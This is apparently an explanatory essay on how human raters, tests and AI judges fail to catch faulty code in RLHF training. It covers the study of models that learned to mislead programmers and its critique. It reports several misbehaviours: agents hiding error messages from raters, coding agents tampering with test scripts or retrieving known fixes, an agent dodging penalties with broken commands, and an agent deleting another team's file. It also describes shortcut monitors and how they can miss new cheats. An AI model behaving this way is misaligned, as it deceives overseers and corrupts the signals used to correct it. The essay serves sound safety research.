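| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

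A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

Real labels may be worse than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about chat answers, are unreliable. If these were all random reversals, the labels would still favor the better answer on average, but only about a fifth as strongly.

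However, that paper also argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous requests, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise treats the chance of an error as depending on the content of the pair. An average error rate can therefore hide pairs where most labels are wrong. If the error rate is 10% on four fifths of the pairs and 60% on the rest, the average is only 20%. But on that remaining fifth, most labels favour the worse answer, and collecting more of them would only make the reward model more likely to score the worse answer higher.

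### Mistakes that favour the same program

Defects that appear only in edge cases could easily produce pairs like these. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Program A is correct. Program B fails on an edge case but looks cleaner. A rater notices the fault with probability d and then picks A. A rater who doesn't notice it picks B with probability q, because it looks better. The chance of picking A is therefore

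d + (1 − d)(1 − q) = 1 − q + dq.

Suppose 20% of raters notice the fault in a program and choose the correct alternative, while 70% of the remaining raters prefer the faulty program. Only 44% of all raters then choose the correct program, and the reward model that best fits these choices scores the faulty one 0.24 points higher. This happens even though no rater knowingly preferred faulty code.

Asking more people makes this worse. A majority of three such raters picks A only 41% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 11% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree gives worse labels than taking the majority, because just 33% of those labels favour A. Wang and colleagues' filter was less strict, but it has the same weakness because it removes disagreements, and when most people miss a fault, the disagreement often comes from the one person who saw it.

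If d rises to 0.6, the chance of picking A is 0.72, and a majority of three gets it right 81% of the time. The labels favour the correct program when 1 − q + dq is greater than one half, which means

d > 1 − 1 / (2q).

| Chance of picking B when the fault goes unnoticed (q) | Chance of noticing needed for the labels to favour A (d) |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 0% |
| 60% | more than 17% |
| 70% | more than 29% |
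| 80% | more than 37.5% |
| 90% | more than 44% |
| 100% | more than 50% |

If the faulty program, B, looks no better than the correct one, A, the labels favour A as long as some raters notice the fault. If more than half of the raters notice it, the labels favour A however good B looks.

Some detection rates from code review are below these thresholds. In Braz and colleagues' first experiment, 21% of reviewers spotted the missing check for a negative number of days, which is too few if q is 0.7, while 65% spotted the SQL injection, which is enough for any q. But those reviewers saw only one program. A rater who sees both may notice that A checks for something that B ignores. When Liu and colleagues' developers compared correct and faulty programs, which they could also test, the majority rarely chose the faulty one. So a reversal is probably not the usual outcome. It is most likely when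 the fault is obscure and raters work quickly or outside their expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that human annotators may not be experts in every type of coding problem, and reports that AI models labelled these problems more reliably.

A reward model generalizes across the pairs it is trained on, so if raters favour tidy code in thousands of them, it can learn to score tidy code higher in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about bias that depends on raters' state while they work. A shift from 50% to 53% in the chance that a rater prefers one answer hardly matters on a single pair, but the same shift across a whole class of requests gives one style of answer a consistent advantage.

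The NVIDIA labels show something similar. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on their code pairs alone and tested it on RM-Bench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. The benchmark also varies the length and formatting of the answers:

| Which answer is longer or has more formatting | Reward model prefers the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 94.0% |
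| Neither | 82.1% |
| The incorrect one | 52.2% |

These results cover chat, maths and safety questions as well as code. On the coding questions in another benchmark, JudgeBench, the same reward model was right only 54.8% of the time. Reward models trained only on NVIDIA's general labels or only on its science labels depended less on presentation, scoring 67.5% and 70.1% respectively in the hardest condition, so the code labels probably contributed to the problem.

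The raters didn't necessarily miss faults. Wang and colleagues point out that they had told raters to value comments and style, whereas the benchmarks measure only correctness. A rater who sees a small fault and forgives it gives the same label as one who never saw it, so the reward model learns the same thing from both.

Making the pairs deliberately is one way to avoid the problem. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a dataset whose creators planted bugs in programs, paired each broken version with a corrected one, and removed giveaways such as comments about the error. The labels are therefore correct by construction, and the reward model has little difference in style to learn from.

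### When part of the work is hidden

Raters may also lack the evidence they need, however carefully they read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a rater sees only part of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose whichever option seems better on average given that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then selects the agent whose work looks best to raters, though another agent's work may be better.

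Call the average quality of an agent's work J and the average quality it appears to have J_obs. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If no agent both is best and looks best, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is truly best. The left side of the equation is then larger for it, so its E⁺ must be larger, its E⁻ smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better while raters overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real quality to make raters underestimate it less. Neither term implies that the agent intends to mislead anyone. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also applies to DPO.

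Their coding example is an agent that has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can discard error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command. The log then contains nothing about CUDA, and the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it.

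Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater values a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they will value the silent log at −1 and a visible error message at −5. Training on such judgments teaches the agent to hide its errors. The incentive disappears only if the rater is suspicious enough and penalises hiding an error more than making one.

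But a rater's suspicion can also make the agent worse. In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a successful installation of NumPy prints nothing. If the rater suspects that the agent skipped the step because the log shows no output, the agent learns to add `--verbose`, which fills the log with details the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater is too trusting, the agent can learn to skip the installation. Telling raters to be more sceptical therefore isn't enough, because missing output can result from either a hidden failure or a successful step.

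*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two related problems at Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its work. At first, Cursor's engineers discarded cases where the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted against it. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed and fixed both problems. The training system, rather than a person, failed to register the bad results, but the incentive was the same as with the hidden error message.

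Someone comparing two complete programs can see every line, so Lang and colleagues' examples may seem not to apply. But their proof allows the rater to hold any belief about what happened, however mistaken. It therefore also covers a reader who sees the whole program and wrongly believes that it handles an empty list. The proof doesn't show how much worse the resulting model would be, and it describes an agent that training has perfected, which real training never achieves. (The next section covers experiments on whether it happens in practice.)

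In principle, developers could correct for what raters can't see if they knew what raters believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and the corrected training found the best behaviour in three. But they had supplied the simulated rater's beliefs themselves, and real raters' beliefs are much harder to know.

### What preferences offer that tests don't

Developers who respond to these problems by training only on automatic tests may lose useful human judgments. A rater may have a good reason to choose the cleaner program, because somebody will have to maintain it. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in their comments, structure, efficiency or readability. Both programs in each pair were supposed to work, so testing them for correctness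 couldn't show which was better.

In one pair, both versions of the code calculated Fibonacci numbers, but one had few comments and the other had many. The three raters answered 5, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer few comments) to 5 (strongly prefer many). The raters differed in taste, so a method that treats the minority label as an error would be wrong to remove it.

The same example shows how easily a defect gets into preference data. The version with few comments prints "Incorrect input" for numbers below 0 and returns fixed values for 1 and 2. Given 0, it calls itself with −1 and −2, gets no number back from either call, and crashes when it tries to add the results. If 0 is a permitted input, the program is faulty. The raters' task was to judge the comments, so a reward model can't learn about the crash from their answers.

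Preferences can also show whether the code is what the user wanted. Chi and colleagues note that a slightly wrong suggestion may still save a developer time, although it would fail a test. Their ranking of ten models had almost no correlation with most test-based benchmarks (0.1 or less) but a correlation of 0.62 with the coding section of another arena. They think this suggests that people notice things that tests don't measure. That's plausible, but the tasks were also very different, and users of both arenas could miss the same mistakes.

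Users' replies are another source of this information. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant, labels each reply as positive or negative feedback, and gives a reason. The model also records whether the engineer's complaint was fair. An engineer can complain that the assistant solved the wrong problem, which a test written for the wrong problem wouldn't reveal.

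Much of the difficulty comes from combining correctness and style in one label. BigCodeArena lets volunteers vote separately on correctness, efficiency and maintainability. *Themis* (2026) trains reward models to score code on five criteria, using over 350,000 pairs taken largely from changes that programmers made for a single purpose. If a reward model learns a rater's preference for tidier code only as information about tidiness, the rater's mistake about correctness does less damage.

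Letting raters run the code should also help, by raising d. Zhuo and colleagues didn't measure whether it made their volunteers more accurate, because nobody had established which programs were correct. But they tested how well 15 AI models could predict the volunteers' votes, and 13 predicted them better when given the results of running the code as well as the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, improved from 56.7% to 62.3%. So the votes seem to reflect what the programs did, and not only how the code looked.

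Running the code doesn't settle every comparison. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found near-ties 41% of the time in BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena, where people mostly compare written answers. Running the code also helps much more with some defects than others. A broken photo gallery is obvious on the screen, but a function that fails only on an empty list looks fine until a rater tries one.

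## Does training on human approval make faulty code more convincing?

If raters tend to miss the same kinds of defect, training a model on their approval could teach it to write faulty code that people are more likely to accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with programmers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The programmers accepted 29.6% of the model's faulty programs before it was trained this way and 47.9% afterward. A later critique found problems in the training code, and the two teams disagree about how much these matter.

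### A stand-in for human judgment

Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small coding model, to imitate reference solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming puzzles. The problems have an average of about 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Nobody had collected enough human judgments of such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers used a rule instead. In a pilot study, raters often judged programs by running a few simple tests. They wrote 2.4 per program on average and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those the starting model's programs passed most often. Under a rule like this, the function `average` could earn the full reward while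 failing on an empty list.

The rule predicted people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as another person's verdicts did (0.63). The full set of tests predicted them less well (0.49), so raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing two easy tests than with being correct. Still, the model never trained on human labels. The rule also leaves out comments and layout, which people respond to when they compare programs and which NVIDIA's raters were supposed to consider.

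### What the raters accepted

The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The researchers had hired 20 but dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly. The raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after training, and no rater saw the same problem twice.

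The study also included a reading task, in which 35 other people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. For that task the researchers did use reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False acceptance, before and after training |
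|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval came mostly from mistakes.

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems can't distort the comparison. There were about 100 such programming problems. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the 18-point rise would be about 13 points either way. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

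The students put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs.

The students' reported confidence is harder to interpret because of how they were paid. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" earned $2. If a student's chance of being right is p, claiming full confidence pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and claiming 75% pays 2 + 2p. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above one sixth, so even a student guessing at random between the two verdicts would earn more on average by claiming it. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so the payments probably raised false acceptance by encouraging students to guess. But the same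 payments applied to both versions of the model, so they can't easily explain the difference between them.

### How the faulty programs changed

After training, the model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job) and more complicated branches and loops. Some passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first test.

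Wen and colleagues give an example in which a list contains only 1s and −1s. For each query, which is a pair of positions, the program must print 1 if it's possible to rearrange the list so that the numbers from the first position to the second add up to 0. Otherwise it must print 0. Both versions of the model got this wrong. The starting model's program worked roughly like this:

```python
numbers.sort()

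def check(left, right):
    return numbers[left - 1] + numbers[right - 1] == 0
```

The function adds only the numbers at the two ends of the range, although the problem asks about every number in it. If the list is −1, 1, 1 and the query covers all three, the ends add up to 0 and the function returns `True`, which is wrong because three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to 0. A reader can see that something is missing without tracing the whole program.

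The core of the trained model's program was closer to this, where `n` is the length of the list:

```python
queries.sort(key=lambda query: query[1])
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += numbers[i]
    while queries and queries[0][1] <= i:
        left, right = queries.pop(0)
        answers.append(int(total == numbers[left - 1]))
while queries:
    queries.pop(0)
    answers.append(0)
```

To trace this program, a reader has to track a running total, a shrinking list of queries and the position in the loop. One defect is that `i` never gets beyond n − 1, so the main loop never handles queries that end at the last number, and the final loop answers 0 to all of them. For the list 1, −1 and a query covering both numbers, the program prints 0 when the correct answer is 1.

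That is about as simple as a test can be, yet this program passed every test its rater wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version with `check`. Luck may have helped, because each answer can only be 0 or 1. But if the rater's tests had been as hard as the full set, the program would have had only about a 2% chance of passing three in a row (0.268³). The rater's tests were probably much easier, like the two that determined the reward.

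The researchers chose this pair to illustrate their point, and it isn't clear how typical it is. They report pass rates for four pairs of faulty programs, and in two of them the trained model's program passed more of the full tests than the starting model's. A program that fails only on unusual inputs is harder to catch than one that fails on nearly everything. The researchers counted both kinds as wrong, so false acceptance may have risen partly because some of the faulty programs had become closer to correct.

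Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that earned the reward only if its code passed all the tests, and had people judge its output on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less. Because the training method was the same, this is good evidence that the weak reward caused most of the effect.

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this study's model. The researchers see this as a warning about relying on such detectors. The model may also have had no internal sign for the detector to find, because nothing in its training required it to tell its faulty programs from its correct ones.

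### Were the raters reading or testing?

The students could run the code, so the 47.9% measures what people accept after some mixture of reading and testing. It isn't an error rate for mental simulation, and we can't compare it directly with detection rates from code review.

Reading did help the raters with the starting model's programs. They often began by looking for lines likely to fail on an edge case. In one problem, a ticket seller has to give change using the banknotes from earlier customers. The starting model's program read the previous two notes without checking that there were two, and the rater noticed. Wen and colleagues say the line would go out of bounds. In Python, it would more often use the wrong note than crash, because position −1 means the last entry, but the line is suspicious either way. The trained model's program had no such obvious weak point, and its rater accepted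 it after it passed all five tests the rater had written.

The researchers think less readable code led raters to read less and test more. This makes sense for someone with ten minutes, because running a test is much quicker than tracing the loop above. But it also meant that raters relied on simple tests, which the model had learned to pass.

The evidence for this shift comes mainly from the raters' written explanations and a few selected cases. If raters had largely given up on reading the code, they should have written many more tests, but the number of tests rose only slightly. The experiment also had no group that could only read the code, and none that saw the same faulty programs in a tidier form, so it can't show how much of the rise in mistaken approvals came from poor readability and how much from programs that passed simple tests.

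It's also unclear why the code became less readable, since the reward took no account of readability.

### Problems in the training code

One possible explanation is that the original training code limited the length of text, which the original paper didn't mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found these limits when they examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Models like this one process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The code cut off each programming problem after 384 tokens, which left about a third of the problems incomplete (the critique gives both 30% and 35%). The model also couldn't write more than 384 tokens, so a longer program would end partway through and probably fail its tests.

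Chandna and colleagues argue that both limits could have made the programs harder to read. The output limit favours dense code, and a model that sees only part of a problem may add complications to cover requirements it can't see. The output limit could explain the drop in helper functions, but not the example above, where the trained model's full program is the longer of the two. The control experiment is also evidence against the limits being the main cause. If training on the full tests used the same limits, as seems likely, those programs should have become more misleading too.

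The reading task had a more serious problem. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. An AI model compared the full and shortened texts and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the text. The model being trained usually had no way to work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check whether it had, so a persuasive argument was the easiest way to earn a high score.

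Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then supplied the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

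Chandna and colleagues also cut the text again while keeping the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Their summary attributes the original fall entirely to the missing text, but the fall disappeared even with the text still missing, so the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference too. The rerun shows that the original result for this task was fragile, and that the model could learn to answer correctly when it had the information.

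They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat either human study. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

### The original team's reply

The version of the critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they built flaws into the rewards on purpose, to imitate imperfect human supervision, but didn't intend the model to deceive people. They didn't tell it to mislead anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In the programming task, the intended flaw was that people have little time to write tests, and the hard-to-read programs were an unplanned result.

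The researchers left the text out of the reward model's input because people with only a few minutes can't check a long article either. They argue that this is realistic because popular training software often cuts texts short. They concede that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid shortening texts, but say that many others may not.

I find the reply convincing on the two-test reward, because Wen's team described it openly in the paper and the pilot gave them a good reason to choose it. The reply is much weaker on the incomplete problems, which the paper never mentioned and which a developer who noticed them would normally try to fix. Wen's team now call the study a "model organism", an artificial example of a problem created in order to study it, but in the paper they said they were studying misleading behaviour that arises naturally from standard practice. A reader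 on LessWrong objected that neither they nor the researchers citing the study had understood it as artificial.

The human-evaluation result for code largely holds. The critique gives no reason to doubt that the students accepted more faulty programs after the model was trained, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the length limits explained most of the effect. But the experiment is better described as training on weak tests than as RLHF. It shows that people's approval becomes less reliable when the training reward misses the same defects that people miss.

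Raters who value tidy code would probably discourage the tangled loops that the students struggled with, so training on real preference labels might instead teach a model to write faulty code that is pleasant to read. We can't tell from Wen and colleagues' results how often people would accept such code.

### Does the model learn new mistakes?

Later work has tested parts of this without human raters. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small models on short Python problems, rewarding one version for passing the original tests (about three per problem) and another for passing about 105 extra tests per problem. In the main experiment, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems, and statistical analysis ruled out a gap much above 0.75 points.

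The weak tests did reward faulty programs. About 2,800 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% of these were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, and the models had made the same kinds of mistake before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through, and finds no sign that the models learned to exploit the tests.

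This is some evidence that a model trained on a few weak tests won't always learn to exploit them. It doesn't overturn the result with the students, because Zhang's models were smaller (at most 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Wen and colleagues' model) and worked on much easier problems. Wen and colleagues also based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem. Most importantly, Zhang measured whether programs were correct, and programs can become more convincing to people without becoming more or less correct.

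Faulty code can also become more convincing without any training, if someone picks the most convincing of many attempts. Suppose a reviewer accepts 30% of faulty programs, and a model produces 16 faulty programs for the same problem. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or more than 99%. Real mistakes aren't independent, so the true chance would be lower, but picking this way still favours programs whose defects the reviewer can't see.

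*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found this effect with AI judges that had no reference solution to compare the code with. Using a judge's opinion to choose the best of 16 programs led most of the judges to accept too many wrong ones, much as training against a judge had. The result depended heavily on the instructions. One judge, Llama 3.1, was slightly too harsh under strict instructions and far too lenient after one word of them was changed. The experiment did not test human judges, but a developer who asks an AI for several versions and keeps the one that looks best selects code in the same way.

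## What can support or replace the human reader?

Running a program avoids the mistakes readers make when tracing it, because a computer doesn't mix up two variables or forget a value. Other aids suggest inputs the reader hasn't thought of, or go through the orders in which threads can run. All of these aids still require somebody to decide what the code should do.

### Training on tests

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check, usually a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, explains how to build such checks from the history of open-source projects. When a developer has fixed a bug and added tests for it in the same change, the researchers' software separates the two and restores the faulty code. The model being trained gets a description of the bug and tries to repair the code. A script then runs the developer's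 tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The researchers use a script only if it gives 0 for the faulty code and 1 for the developer's own fix.

The model typically makes several attempts at each task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and training scores each attempt by taking its reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and subtracting the average reward of the other seven. A passing attempt then scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a failing one scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, so training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. If all eight fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Nobody has to read the programs, so a rater's mistake in tracing the code can't affect the reward.

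*The Verification Horizon* reports that "the vast majority" of agent training depends on test suites, and that the developers of Kimi, GLM and Cursor's models also use such tasks.

Human judgment remains important where tests are hard to write. A web page can run without errors and still have a broken animation or an ugly layout. However, the Qwen team found that human raters tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly, and that a detailed checklist reduced the problem.

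The team also trains on the replies that senior engineers give a coding assistant. Excluding the opening request of each conversation, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. Engineers rarely praise working code and usually go straight to their next request, but an engineer who has overlooked a defect will do the same. Even so, training on this feedback raised the model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

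### When the tests are wrong

Tests check only the inputs that somebody chose, so they can miss the same edge cases that a reader misses. The EvalPlus project showed this in 2023 with HumanEval, a set of about 160 small Python problems that many developers used to compare models. When the project gave the problems about 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%.

Some test suites accept code that does nothing. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 problems in Java and 230 in Python. For 20 of the Java problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. The tests for 26 of the other 210 (12%) accepted either an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value such as 0. In Python, the tests for only one problem accepted such a function,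 but 39 reference solutions failed. A model trained on those 39 problems could lose reward for correct code.

More tests don't help if they check the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of tasks whose tests have nothing to do with the instructions, or require the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Some instructions refer to private discussions that the model can't access. The Qwen team built an AI agent to find such tasks by exploring the code and running commands. About a quarter of the agent's positive verdicts on whether the tests match the instructions disagreed with human labels, even in the best configuration.

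Filtering the tasks this way still improved training. The resulting model did better on two of three benchmarks and about as well on the third. Bad tasks were also much more common among those that a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may be impossible.

### When models game the tests

Zhang's small models showed no sign of learning to exploit weak tests, but agents that can search files and browse the web have many more opportunities to get the reward without doing the intended work. This is called reward hacking. A coding agent can do it by editing the tests, writing code that handles only the visible test cases, or looking up the original fix.

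In runs that the Qwen team examined, agents passed the tests on about 60% of tasks overall, but only 41% of the time when they tampered with the test scripts. The researchers attribute the lower rate to their earlier work on closing loopholes, though agents may also have tampered mostly when they were already failing. Agents retrieved a copy of the solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those runs passed, so training would tend to encourage this behavior.

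The team then added a monitor that checks each run for known shortcuts, such as opening the web page with the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
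| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose by half after training with the monitor, although the total alone makes the model look worse. But the same kind of monitor both shaped the training and measured the result, so a model that had learned a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise would count as honest.

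Other developers have found the same problem in tests of finished models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the non-profit MIRI (Rogero, 2026), describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" and warns that its own tool for detecting cheating may miss cases.

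Catching one cheating agent may not stop the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything they could copy. Even when a teammate's cheat was labelled as rejected, it still showed the other agents how to cheat, and most copied it.

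Published cheating rates need careful reading because some count more than the gaming of tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is bad behaviour but didn't fool a test.

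The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, is far too large to be due to this imprecision. None of these rates measures how often a model's ordinary code passes its tests despite containing a defect.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognising when a coding agent cheats. It instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but agents may find others.

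### AI critics

An AI critic reads a program and lists possible defects. This can help a reader who knows a rule but hasn't thought of the input that breaks the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir_old/passwords` also starts that way, so the function would open a file it should refuse. The paper's critic, CriticGPT, pointed out that similarly named directories would get through.

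CriticGPT's training used RLHF but avoided much of the usual problem with human labels. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described them, and then rated several critiques of the code. A rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique mentions it.

To compare the critic with people, the researchers had contractors review code with and without the critic's help. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

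| Reviewer | Bugs found | False alarms and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Adding a person to the critic mainly reduced false alarms. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. McAleese and colleagues think people found fewer bugs than the critic mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know the libraries involved. The inserted bugs were also harder to find than the mistakes people usually catch in ChatGPT's code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases.

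A critic that makes more comments finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels. In the earlier example of raters choosing between a correct program and a tidier faulty one, raising the share who notice the fault from 20% to 60% made the labels favour the correct program. A critic could plausibly produce that increase. But if it keeps missing one kind of defect, or keeps objecting to something harmless, every rater who relies on it will make the same mistake, and adding more raters won't correct it.

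McAleese and colleagues didn't train a programming model on labels made with the critic's help, so they couldn't show that it would write better code. They tested the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that there was one serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The difference isn't a reliable estimate of the critic's benefit, because the first group included only cases the critic had flagged, and reading the critiques may have led some raters to give harsher ratings.

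### Reviewing code with an AI review in hand

A reviewer who starts from an AI's list of problems may stop looking for others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and roughly a quarter to a third affected what the program did.

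Developers reviewed some programs without help, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was automatic.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
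| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who were given GPT-4's review did no better than those without it, even though the review listed 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had found half of the problems by themselves, independently of the list, their finds and the list together would have covered about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). Even without that independence, the total should have been above half unless GPT-4 found only what people would have found anyway.

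This may be because developers given GPT-4's review mostly kept to the places it listed. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without an AI review. In one program, GPT-4 missed that the code converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

The extra problems that developers reported with GPT-4's help were mostly minor. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but the experiment gives no sign that even a complete AI review saved time. Developers also have to spend time checking the AI's list. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code first and the AI's review afterwards. That seems sensible, though they didn't test it.

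These results look less encouraging than those for CriticGPT, but in both studies a person and an AI together found about as much as one of them could find alone. CriticGPT's help raised the contractors' score because it was better than they were at finding bugs. GPT-4 with a simple request was no better than the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study, so it didn't raise theirs. Current models are much stronger, which should make their reviews more useful but also gives reviewers more reason to stop reading the code themselves.

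### AI judges

An AI judge gives a verdict on the code, so no person has to read it. If the judge doesn't run the code, it has to predict what the program would do, much as a human reader does. In tests from 2025, judges that were simply asked whether a program was correct were right 52% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

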